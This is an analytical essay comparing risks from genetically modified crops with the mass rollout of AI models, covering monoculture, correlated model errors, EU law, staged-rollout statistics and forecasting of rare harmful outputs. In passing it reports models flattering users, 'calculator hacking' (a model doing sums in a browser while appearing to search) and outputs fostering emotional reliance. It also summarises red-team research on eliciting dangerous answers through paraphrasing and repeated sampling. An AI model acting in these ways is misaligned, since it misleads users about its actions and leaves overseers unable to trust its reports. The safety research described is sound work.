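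The FDA concluded that LLRICE601 posed no concern for food or feed safety. Regulators had already reviewed other crops containing the protein that the inserted gene produces. In November 2006 APHIS gave the strain nonregulated status, and it later closed the case without penalising Bayer. The trade took longer to recover. Cummings, the head of the USA Rice Federation, told the industry that eight years passed before the government again let exporters state that no transgenic rice was on sale in the United States.

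Consumers were lucky in the strain that escaped, since a harmful one could have spread the same way. The trials had ended with nothing unusual in the field reports, and more than four years passed before anyone noticed that the rice had left the test sites. APHIS's *Noncompliance History* describes other escapes. Wind carried engineered grass seed off a test site in Oregon, and engineered wheat turned up in Montana in 2014 at a station where researchers had last tested it in 2003. Stray maize engineered to make pharmaceuticals also got into a soybean harvest, and officials destroyed 500,000 bushels. The agency reports no adverse effects from any of these incidents. They still support part of the argument by Taleb and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could contain a modified crop. Their paper emphasised cross-breeding with wild plants, but people handling seed can apparently spread even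 a crop that seldom crosses.

### Breeding, monoculture and potatoes

Trevor Charles, a biologist whose review prompted a published reply from Taleb and colleagues, thought they should have compared genetic engineering with its real alternative, modern breeding programmes, which are also deliberate and designed, instead of with the selective farming of our ancestors. They replied that modern breeding of food crops is the same gradual selection our ancestors practised, and that it stays safe because breeders find it hard to make a large functional change and have it widely adopted.

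This reply is stronger on how breeders make a plant than on how quickly the plant spreads. Clearfield rice also tolerates a herbicide, but breeders produced it by inducing mutations, which the 2004 ranking of techniques rated the riskiest method. By 2006 it covered about 34% of the rice acreage in the American South. The APHIS rules on notified trials did not cover Clearfield because they applied to engineered plants. Similarly, Beckett reported that in the British trials the crops with the best and worst results for wildlife were both conventional. If the danger is fast and wide adoption, it also applies to bred varieties and new farming methods, and gene insertion is a poor marker for it.

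Charles considered monoculture a separate matter, but the authors added that engineered crops had been a key part of how companies promoted it in modern farming. *Herbicide resistance and biodiversity* offers some support, concluding that herbicide-resistant crops will probably encourage monoculture. Even so, a country could address monoculture without limiting genetic engineering. It could require farmers to plant several varieties, engineered or not, which would reduce the harm that any one faulty variety could do.

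Charles also asked for evidence that modified crops spread uncontrollably, and found it odd that the authors treated invasive species as the milder danger, since invasive species by definition enter ecosystems that evolved without them. The authors cited a 2013 atlas of escaped engineered plants, and added that a natural species, unlike an engineered one, should be safe wherever conditions resemble those of its home. They also pointed out that the United States restricts imports of foreign plants and food to protect its farms, yet allows large plantings of engineered crops without comparable tests. This inconsistency is a fair criticism of the regulations, but it is a better argument for testing the crops than for keeping them off the market.

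The potato is a harder case for the paper's argument. From the sixteenth century onwards, Europeans brought potatoes, tomatoes and other American plants to the Old World, abruptly and without trials, and no ecological disaster followed. One of the paper's two answers is that people in the Americas had developed these plants locally over a long time, so a harmful plant would have failed before it could spread. But that testing took place in American ecosystems, and the paper itself argues that a species becomes dangerous when people move it out of the place where it evolved. A defender could reply that Europe was similar enough, but nobody could have known that in advance.

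The other answer is the comparison with Russian roulette, in which surviving so far is little evidence of safety. This argument is sounder and does not depend on where potatoes came from. It also applies to any new thing, engineered or not.

### What thirty clean years are worth

Farmers began growing engineered crops commercially in 1996. Charles stated in 2014 that nobody had ever reported harm to human health from genetic modification. A decade earlier, the British science review that Beckett cited had found no verifiable ill effects after seven years of extensive consumption by people and animals. Taleb and colleagues disagreed, citing among other work a 2011 Canadian study that had looked for pesticides associated with modified foods in mothers' blood. A study of that kind is evidence of exposure rather than injury. In any case, Taleb and colleagues do not think the case for precaution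 needs evidence of harm.

Suppose that growing genetically modified crops carried the same independent chance of ruin every year. If that chance were 10%, thirty years without ruin would have had a probability of only about 4%, so the clean record is strong evidence against a risk that large. If the chance were 1% a year, the probability would have been 74%, and at 0.1% a year, 97%. The record is therefore weak evidence against the small risks that are central to the ruin argument. But it is equally weak evidence against small risks from anything else people have done for thirty years, so the argument needs a further reason to single out engineered crops.

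That reason has to come from the biology of how a crop could do harm and how far the harm could spread. Researchers have studied parts of this question. Meissle, Naranjo and Romeis (2022), in *Does the growing of Bt maize change abundance or ecological function*, mention hundreds of studies of the environmental effects of modified crops over 25 years. Their own review examines whether maize that makes its own insecticide affects animals other than the pests it targets. A study like this can rule out a particular route to disaster, which a count of years without disaster cannot do. Taleb and colleagues object that researchers can only examine the routes they have thought of. Yet they accept small-scale nuclear power because of such research. Their dispute with biologists is therefore partly about whether scientists understand modified plants as well as they understand reactors.

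One harm, herbicide-resistant weeds, emerged only after years of widespread use. By 2015 herbicide-tolerant crops covered about 150 million hectares, according to *Weeds and ground-dwelling predators′ response to two different weed management systems*, and relying on a single herbicide over such areas favours weeds that survive it. When Charles cited a 2014 analysis against the claim that modified crops lead to more pesticide use, the authors replied that resistant weeds were already pushing pesticide use up again. Opposition politicians had raised the same problem in Parliament in 2004, asking whether Britain's trials should have lasted longer. Resistant weeds are a costly nuisance but far from ruin, since farmers can change sprays or rotate crops. But each British site tested one crop's effect on wildlife and would not have revealed resistant weeds, which take many seasons of the same herbicide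 to evolve.

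## Are AI models released to everyone at once, and does the comparison with crops hold?

In February 2026 OpenAI said that more than 900 million people used its chat assistant, ChatGPT, every week. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reports that by early December OpenAI put the figure at over 1.2 billion, including more than 100 million paying users. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users less than four years after its launch, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Meta reported a billion monthly users for its Meta AI assistant in May 2025, and Google reported 650 million a month for its Gemini app that October, though monthly counts run higher than weekly ones.

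How quickly these people get a new model depends on the model. OpenAI released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and promised it to paying customers within days. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans began to get it a day later. Subscribers on the $20 plan then received it gradually, as *ChatGPT Astra Reaches Plus Subscribers for 20 US Dollars a Month* describes. 9to5Mac attributed the slow pace to OpenAI's finding that Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy.

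Most ChatGPT users don't pay, and the model they use changed much faster than the flagship, which went out in steps over days. On 7 October OpenAI began moving all paid plans to GPT-6 Sol, a version for everyday conversation, and the next day it began moving free users to a sibling, GPT-6 Luna. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) adds that OpenAI's safety report showed worse results than before on some tests involving teenagers. The one-day gap between paying and free users is too short to serve as a trial, because only a very fast harm would appear in time.

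### One model behind many products

Many people also use a model without opening its maker's app. OpenAI sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send text to the model and receive an answer. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026), published on the day of the launch, notes that OpenAI also offers Astra through Amazon's cloud service. A bank's help desk and a law firm's research tool can therefore run on the same model, and their customers may not know which model it is.

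*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes how each British financial firm makes a reasonable choice of supplier, but the sector ends up depending on a handful of outside models. No single firm can see that dependence from its own position or remove it with its own controls. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified it as a possible source of systemic risk. *AI and Systemic Risk*, a column by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and two officials of the European Systemic Risk Board, adds that good early performance leads people to trust a system too much, which makes its errors harder to notice.

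Insurers face the same problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said that an insurer may be able to absorb a large loss from one client but cannot easily price a failure at an AI provider that affects many clients at once.

### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Monoculture in AI means that many people or firms rely on one model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, begin with the comparison to farming and then prove that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong.

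In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with an algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators and gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

A small example, worked out here with one of the ranking models in their paper, shows what can happen. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A firm's own evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (Errors follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.) The expected value of a firm's hire is then:

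| | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms switch and end up with 6.18 each, when they could have had 6.21. The loss comes from the firm that hires second, which must take the second name on the list if it shares its rival's. With its own list, it often gets its own first choice, which is worth more on average than the second name on a shared list.

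Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. Under two conditions on the ranking errors, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off overall. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who comes first, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm must do better when its rival ranks less accurately.

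But the theorem doesn't show that the loss is large or common. In the example, the loss is about half a percent, and an algorithm that put the best candidate first 61% of the time would already leave both firms better off than their evaluators did. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. Hiring is also a forgiving case, because a poor hire at one firm does not spread to the next.

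### Do models from different companies fail independently?

If models from different companies made different errors, a user could guard against one model's faults by consulting another, and the number of companies would be a fair measure of diversity. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether errors differ in this way, using more than 350 models. They took existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Helm, which Stanford runs, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

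Two accurate models will often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often they picked the same wrong answer.

| | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 100% |

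Sharing a developer raised the agreement only a little, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Worryingly, pairs of more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

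They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms deciding independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got no interview. Some of that gap is legitimate, because firms that judge well will agree about poor candidates.

Random guessing is too low a baseline, however, because question writers include wrong options that look right, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this when they compared 38 newer models on ten sets of test questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. A pair scores 0 if it shares wrong answers no more often than this estimate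 predicts, and 1 if the overlap is as large as it could be. They also measured how alike the models' ordinary writing was, by testing how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together. The pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 on shared errors, and those with the least similar writing scored 0.086.

Models therefore still share failures under the harder comparison, but much less, and the least similar pairs share about half as much failure as the most similar pairs. The score may still be somewhat too high because it is calculated as if a model were equally likely to fail on every question, when some questions are hard for all the models.

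*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84% of the questions right, worse than the best single model at 91%, even though for 98% of the questions at least one model answered correctly.

Voting worked better on software. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents from several companies write the same program, which decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran the 48 versions that passed a screening test on a million random cases. Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. But when they let groups of three versions vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups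 never failed.

The experiment repeated one from 1986, in which 27 human programmers had also made overlapping mistakes. In both cases the mistakes overlapped largely because parts of the written specification were hard or ambiguous. Correlated error is thus older than AI, but having a few models answer questions for a billion people is new.

The evidence on open-ended writing is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported an average similarity of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to the same open question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the comparison was too easy, because the earlier paper compared answers to the same question with answers to different questions and never measured how much people's answers resemble one another.

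The failures of AI models from different companies are partly correlated, so checking one model against another helps, but less than a second opinion usually does.

### Crops and models side by side

The table compares modified crops with hosted models, which run on computers that the provider controls and which users reach over the internet.

| | Modified crops | Hosted AI models |
|---|---|---|
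| Speed of spread | 94% of American soybeans 18 years after commercial planting began | Every ChatGPT plan within two days |
| Self-reproduction | Seed and pollen can spread without help, depending on the species | None |
| Recall | Very hard for some species | The provider can restore the old version centrally |
| Diversity | Many varieties, which may share an engineered trait | A few large providers, whose models share some errors |
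| Time for selection | One generation a season, and years of field trials | Months before the next version |
| Visibility of harm | Researchers can survey a field, if somebody pays them to | Much of it arises in private conversations that only the provider can study in bulk |

AI exceeds modified crops most in how quickly a new version reaches users. Each farmer has to decide to buy modified seed, and a neighbour may decide not to. When OpenAI changes the default model, free users get the new one without doing anything.

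A hosted AI model is easier to recall than a crop because, unlike the rice that escaped from American test plots, it does not reproduce itself. Its provider can withdraw it in days, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up this power, which makes an open model more like a crop. But a provider that can withdraw a model from everyone can also change it for everyone. Seed companies have never been able to do this, and farmers who disliked a new variety could keep sowing the old one. NDTV reported that when OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in 2026, only paying subscribers could keep the previous model, and only for three months.

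The most serious difference between crops and AI models may be the time available for selection. The default model in ChatGPT changed at least three times between April and October 2026, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5, then to GPT-5.6 and to GPT-6. Some harms, like herbicide-resistant weeds, take years to appear. If an AI model caused a harm that took a year to appear, two or three successors would already have replaced the model, and researchers would struggle to tell which version was responsible.

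An AI provider has records of conversations on a scale that no ecologist ever had in studies of crops, but those records miss much of the harm, which happens when someone acts on an answer after the conversation ends. Developers also use one model to grade another, and Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overrates models less accurate than itself because it marks their shared mistakes as correct.

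### Who has drawn the parallel

Kleinberg and Raghavan compared AI with a uniform field of crops, an image that writers on computer security had used for years. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, discussed AI using Taleb's idea of rare, extreme events that people can explain only afterwards. Kolt argues that companies will not prevent such events on their own, because they face pressure to outpace competitors and do not pay for harm to society at large.

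Kolt's remedy is milder than the 2014 paper's. He would keep cost-benefit analysis but give worst cases more weight, whereas Taleb and colleagues reject the method whenever ruin is possible. He also recommends diversity, but among regulatory strategies, so that one mistaken rule does not leave society exposed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* comes closest to the full ruin argument, but its case for precaution rests more on how extreme the harm could be than on how fast a model spreads.

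### The case against the parallel

In their 2014 paper, Taleb and colleagues accepted small nuclear reactors but not small plantings of genetically modified crops, because plants reproduce. A critic could argue that a hosted AI model may be more like a reactor, because it can't gain users unless its provider lets them in. By the paper's own reasoning, its developer could then manage it with ordinary care while the release is small.

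The evidence on monoculture also falls short of showing ruin. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes systematic risk, which everyone shares and nobody can avoid by diversifying, from systemic risk, which threatens the system as a whole. Studies of shared wrong answers establish systematic risk, but they do not show that a billion people receiving the same wrong answer about Colombian law would cause any system to collapse.

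People may not follow the models closely either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasts of three older models with those on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The models' errors were strongly correlated, at 0.77, partly because all three were predicting the same outcomes. After ChatGPT appeared, the human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts no more than the facts could explain. However, the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. These forecasters were also more accurate than the models, and less expert users may be more easily influenced.

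*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider ready to take over. It also reports that security researchers found most of the known vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale.

These are good reasons to think AI models are easier to contain than corn, and the point about reproduction seems decisive for small releases of hosted models. It is much weaker for a model that already has a billion users. A reactor that served the whole world would be the large-scale nuclear power for which Taleb and colleagues reserved the precautionary principle. Backups help in fewer cases than they seem to, because a company switches to one only when its main model stops working or visibly misbehaves. If the model gives a plausible wrong answer,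 nobody switches, and the backup might have made the same mistake.

People still disagree about whether a hosted model could cause irreversible harm before it can be withdrawn. The comparison with crops cannot settle this, but it does show that the time before withdrawal matters more for AI, because the whole population can be exposed in that time.

### Reach in European law

The European Union has written part of this concern into law. Its AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models, "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach" or due to actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the products that other companies build on a model.

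In practice, a model enters this class mainly because of the computing power used to train it. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold, and under Annex XIII it must consider the number of users. The Commission may presume that a model has a high impact because of its reach once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Kolt had criticised the draft law for neglecting general-purpose systems and large-scale harm, and the final text partly addresses that criticism.

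Like Taleb and colleagues, the law treats wide use as part of the danger. It requires developers of these models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. But it does not require them to widen access in steps or get a public authority's consent at each step, both of which the Union has required of anyone releasing a modified crop since 2001.

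## How much can a staged rollout detect?

Technology companies have long released software in steps, even without a legal duty to do so. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a staged rollout as a sequence of A/B tests that ends when the developer either launches the new version fully or drops it. Apple's App Store lets developers release an update over seven days on a fixed schedule, while Google's Play Console gives them more freedom to set their own schedule.

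At each stage, the developer gives the new version to a share of users, usually chosen at random, and keeps the rest on the old version. The developer then compares the two groups on measures such as crashes, complaints and the share of answers that an automatic grader flags as harmful. A stopping rule, ideally written down before anyone sees the results, sets how bad a measure may get before the release halts. The developer rolls back if any measure passes its limit and otherwise moves to the next stage, which includes more users.

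The comparison group is necessary because the measures can change even when the model doesn't. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed when the next model arrived, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the models' instructions. A developer who compared this week's new version with last week's old one could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the update.

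A developer releasing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, can limit more than the number of users. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists limits on the tools the agent may use, the number of times it may use them, the data it may see, and its running time and budget. It also warns that restoring the old version does not reverse what the agent has already done in the outside world, such as sending a payment.

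### The rule of three

Suppose a harm affects each user independently with probability *p* in a week. The chance that it affects none of the *n* users in a one-week trial is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for surviving repeated exposure to ruin, with users in place of repetitions. When *p* is small, this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if no cases occur among *n* users, the true weekly rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

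The table applies it to a harm that strikes one user in a million per week, in a product that will eventually have 500 million users:

| Users in a one-week trial | Expected cases | Chance of seeing any | Weekly cases among 500 million that a clean trial still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 150,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 15,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1,500 |
| 5 million | 5 | 99% | 300 |
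| 50 million | 50 | Almost 100% | 30 |

A trial of 5 million users would almost certainly reveal this harm, and a trial of 10,000 almost certainly would not. But even if the larger trial found no cases in a week, a slightly rarer harm could still affect about 300 people a week after full release.

The number of cases that could appear at the next stage depends on how much larger that stage is. If a stage has no cases and the next is ten times as big, the next may bring up to 30, whether it has 50,000 users or 50 million. Going straight from 5 million users to 500 million raises the limit to 300. This is the statistical reason for taking many small steps instead of a few large ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method that engineers of driverless cars have built on this idea.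 Early stages keep exposure low, and each period of safe driving supports a stronger prediction about the next.

The 5% in the rule means that a rate above the limit would produce a clean record at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. People often misread it as a statement about how probable it is that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Those prior beliefs matter a great deal when a trial has produced few failures or none. A developer who had good reason to expect a harm should be less reassured by a clean week than one who had no such reason.

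The rule of three is useful for harms that a society can survive many times, but almost useless for ruin. Suppose a single case would be ruinous, and a developer wants to show, with the same 95% confidence, that a year of full use carries less than about a 1% chance of one. The expected number of cases in that year must stay below 0.01, so the trial must include 300 times as much use as the year itself, without a single case. A trial that large would be far more dangerous than the release.

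### What a clean stage can hide

The rule also assumes that someone can recognise each case as caused by the model. That assumption fails when a new version slightly increases something that is already common. Suppose that 1% of users have a spell of severe low mood in any given week, whatever software they use, and that a new model raises this to 1.01%. Among 500 million users, that is 50,000 extra people a week, a hundred times as many as the one-in-a-million harm would affect.

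A trial with 5 million people on each version would find about 50,000 cases in the comparison group and 50,500 in the group using the new version. Chance alone commonly produces a difference of about 300 between groups this large, and a standard test at the 5% level would detect the rise only about one time in three. To detect it four times in five, the developer would need more than 15 million people in each group. If the developer tracks 20 independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless update has a 64% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Halting at every alarm would therefore block most harmless updates. The developer could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but would then miss more of the small real rises.

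Adding users does not help detect a harm that takes a long time to appear. Suppose that a developer releases a model to 1%, 10%, 50% and then all of its 500 million users, a week apart, and that one user in a thousand comes to harm after eight weeks. The rollout finishes before any harm appears. By the time the first 5 million users reach the end of their eighth week and 5,000 of them have been harmed, everyone else has had the model for at least five weeks. If the damage comes from prolonged use, withdrawing the model at that point protects most people. If the first week of use caused the damage but the harm appeared later, about 500,000 people will be harmed whatever the developer does next. The last stage also removes the comparison group, unless the developer kept some people on the old version. The only reliable remedy is to hold an early stage for eight weeks, which requires somebody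 to suspect a slow harm already.

Third, a staged rollout misses harms that nobody measures, because it compares only what its designers chose to record. OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update that flattered users had no direct measure of flattery. GPT-5.1 developed a habit that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later showed that an automated audit of realistic conversations would have found the habit before release.

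Testers can at least estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The statistician I. J. Good worked on this problem in 1953, and it is usually illustrated with animals. After many animals have been recorded, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is roughly the number of species recorded exactly once, divided by the number of animals recorded. In the same way, if 12 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 10,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 12 in 10,000.

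Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapted this idea to how developers test in practice. An ordinary confidence limit is valid for a sample size that the tester fixed in advance. A tester who recalculates it after every session and stops as soon as it looks low enough will too often stop on a lucky streak. The paper's limit holds at every point in the test simultaneously, so the tester can check it as often as they like. On a set of real sessions with coding agents, it was even tighter than the ordinary limit for a single fixed point in the test.

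The method still needs a person or program that can tell whether an output contains a failure. It can therefore limit the chance of an unfamiliar failure that the person or program can recognize, but it gives no protection against one that looks like good work, as flattery did to many of the people who received it.

### Setting the size of each stage

Most developers choose the size of each stage by rule of thumb. Li, Mao and Bojinov worked out how to calculate it so that a release widens as fast as possible within a set limit on damage. The developer first sets a harm budget, the largest acceptable total loss, and a tolerance, the highest acceptable chance of exceeding that budget.

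The loss from one user is the difference between that person's outcome on the new version and what it would have been on the old one. Nobody can observe both, so the comparison group provides an estimate of the outcome on the old version. The total loss is the sum of these differences over everyone who has received the new version.

The developer then divides the tolerance among the stages. If stage *t* may exhaust the budget with probability Δ_*t*, the chance that some stage does so is at most

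1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_*T*)

A developer can use the formula for repeated exposure backwards, fixing the total risk and working out how much each stage may carry. With an overall tolerance of 5% and ten equal stages, each stage may carry a risk of about 0.51%.

Before each stage, the algorithm does four things:

1. It combines the developer's initial beliefs about the two versions with all the results so far, which gives an estimate of the average difference between them and of how uncertain that estimate is.
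2. For any possible number of new users, it predicts the total loss to date, including the coming stage, as a bell curve.
3. It finds the largest number of users for which the part of the curve beyond the budget is no bigger than the stage's tolerance. This takes only the solution of a quadratic equation.
4. It caps the number at half of the available users, because a comparison is most sensitive when the two groups are equal. If no number is safe enough, it assigns nobody to the new version.

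A simplified example shows how the stages can grow as the developer becomes less uncertain. Suppose the budget is 500 points of harm and each stage may carry a 0.51% risk of exceeding it. At first the developer expects no difference between the versions, with a standard deviation of 1 point per user. A bell curve has 0.51% of its area more than about 2.57 standard deviations below the middle, so the first stage can have at most 500 / 2.57, or 194, users. (This ignores random variation between individuals, which matters little here.) If the developer still expects no difference after the first stage and the standard deviation has fallen to 0.2 points, the total can rise to 500 / (0.2 × 2.57), or about 970 users. The next stage can therefore add nearly 780.

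Li, Mao and Bojinov tested the algorithm by simulating 5,000 releases for each of five kinds of outcome, with a tolerance of 5%. In four cases, the releases exhausted the budget only about 1.2% of the time. One of these four had fat tails, but they were mild enough that the outcomes of independent users still averaged out. In the fifth case, the new version got steadily worse with each stage, and the algorithm failed to control the risk because it predicted each stage from the better results of earlier ones. They also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn from group statistics. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen the schedule by judgement, and it roughly matched the one the algorithm produced when it held back much of its budget for later.

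The mathematics requires each user's outcome to be a number that can be added to the others. In the basic version, gains for some users cancel losses for others, so an update that slightly pleased a million people and drove ten to suicide could count as a net benefit. The developer can avoid this by counting only losses or by using a separate measure for grave harms, which the general form of the algorithm permits, but someone still has to decide how many small annoyances equal one serious injury.

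The total is also a simple sum only if one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users have. Li, Mao and Bojinov state this assumption, which amounts to assuming that harm is local and is reasonable for a redesigned web page. When harm spreads from person to person, the loss from a thousand users can be much more than a thousand times the loss from one, and the bell curve does not account for this. Li, Mao and Bojinov call exhausting the harm budget "ruin", but a company that overspends it can halt the release and carry on. The algorithm controls the size of this recoverable loss, which is a different task from preventing the irrecoverable loss that worried Taleb and colleagues.

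### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The rule of three treats all trials without a case alike, although some come much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to estimate risks that a test is too small to show directly. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal thousands of times and a dangerous answer once. The team, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, measured each test request's probability of producing the dangerous answer, which they call its elicitation probability.

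Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities of success, and a larger set of requests is likely to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. They take logarithms twice of the ten highest values from the test, fit a straight line relating the results to the number of requests, and extend the line to make a forecast. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-100-million chance of success, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances are 10^-8 and 10^-6, so the size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter. The line predicts that it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 10,000 requests would then succeed about once in 32,000 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about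 once in 2,400.

Their main experiments used machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, the figure was 72%. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts of the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment would be harmful were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Errors of that size are tolerable when the alternative is no estimate, but they are far too large for anyone to certify that a grave harm is nearly impossible.

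Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, because generating the billions of requests needed to check larger ones was impractical. They expect the trend to continue at larger scales. They assumed that people would make the same kinds of request after release as in the test, but someone trying to misuse a model has good reason to make different ones.

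Jones and colleagues had mostly measured the probability of a single fixed sentence, because sampling thousands of full answers took too much computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) removed this weakness in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They build a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model would have been to write it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model directly, but requires access to the model's internal parameters.

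The team also showed that a single answer to a request reveals little about how a model will respond over many attempts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they sampled one answer to each, and complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. Paraphrasing one request to the model Phi-4 raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Early testers who happen to phrase things differently from later users could therefore give a very misleading picture of the risk.

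*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events in models that outsiders can reach only by sending them text. The method treats a rare event as a chain of more common ones. It finds the worst tenth of responses, for example, then searches among similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and multiplies the fractions, so three steps reach an event with a probability of one in a thousand. As few as 200 trials were enough to estimate how often a model would produce extremely long responses. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn that the results are for comparing models, not for predicting how often users will encounter the behaviour.

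Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, removed the old model's last answer from each, and had a newer model write a replacement. Automatic graders counted the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements to forecast how common each would be in real use. After release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts. Testing on old conversations works like an extra stage before the first one, in which the answers can't harm anyone because nobody receives them.

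According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast of how often a behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where OpenAI could compare the two methods, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while its usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay as it was under the previous model, since many rates barely moved.

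A few errors were large. Williams and colleagues predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. They predicted that 10.6 answers per 100,000 would encourage emotional reliance on the model, and found 32.1. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can reduce. The sample also left out business customers, people who keep their data out of training, and conversations with attached files.

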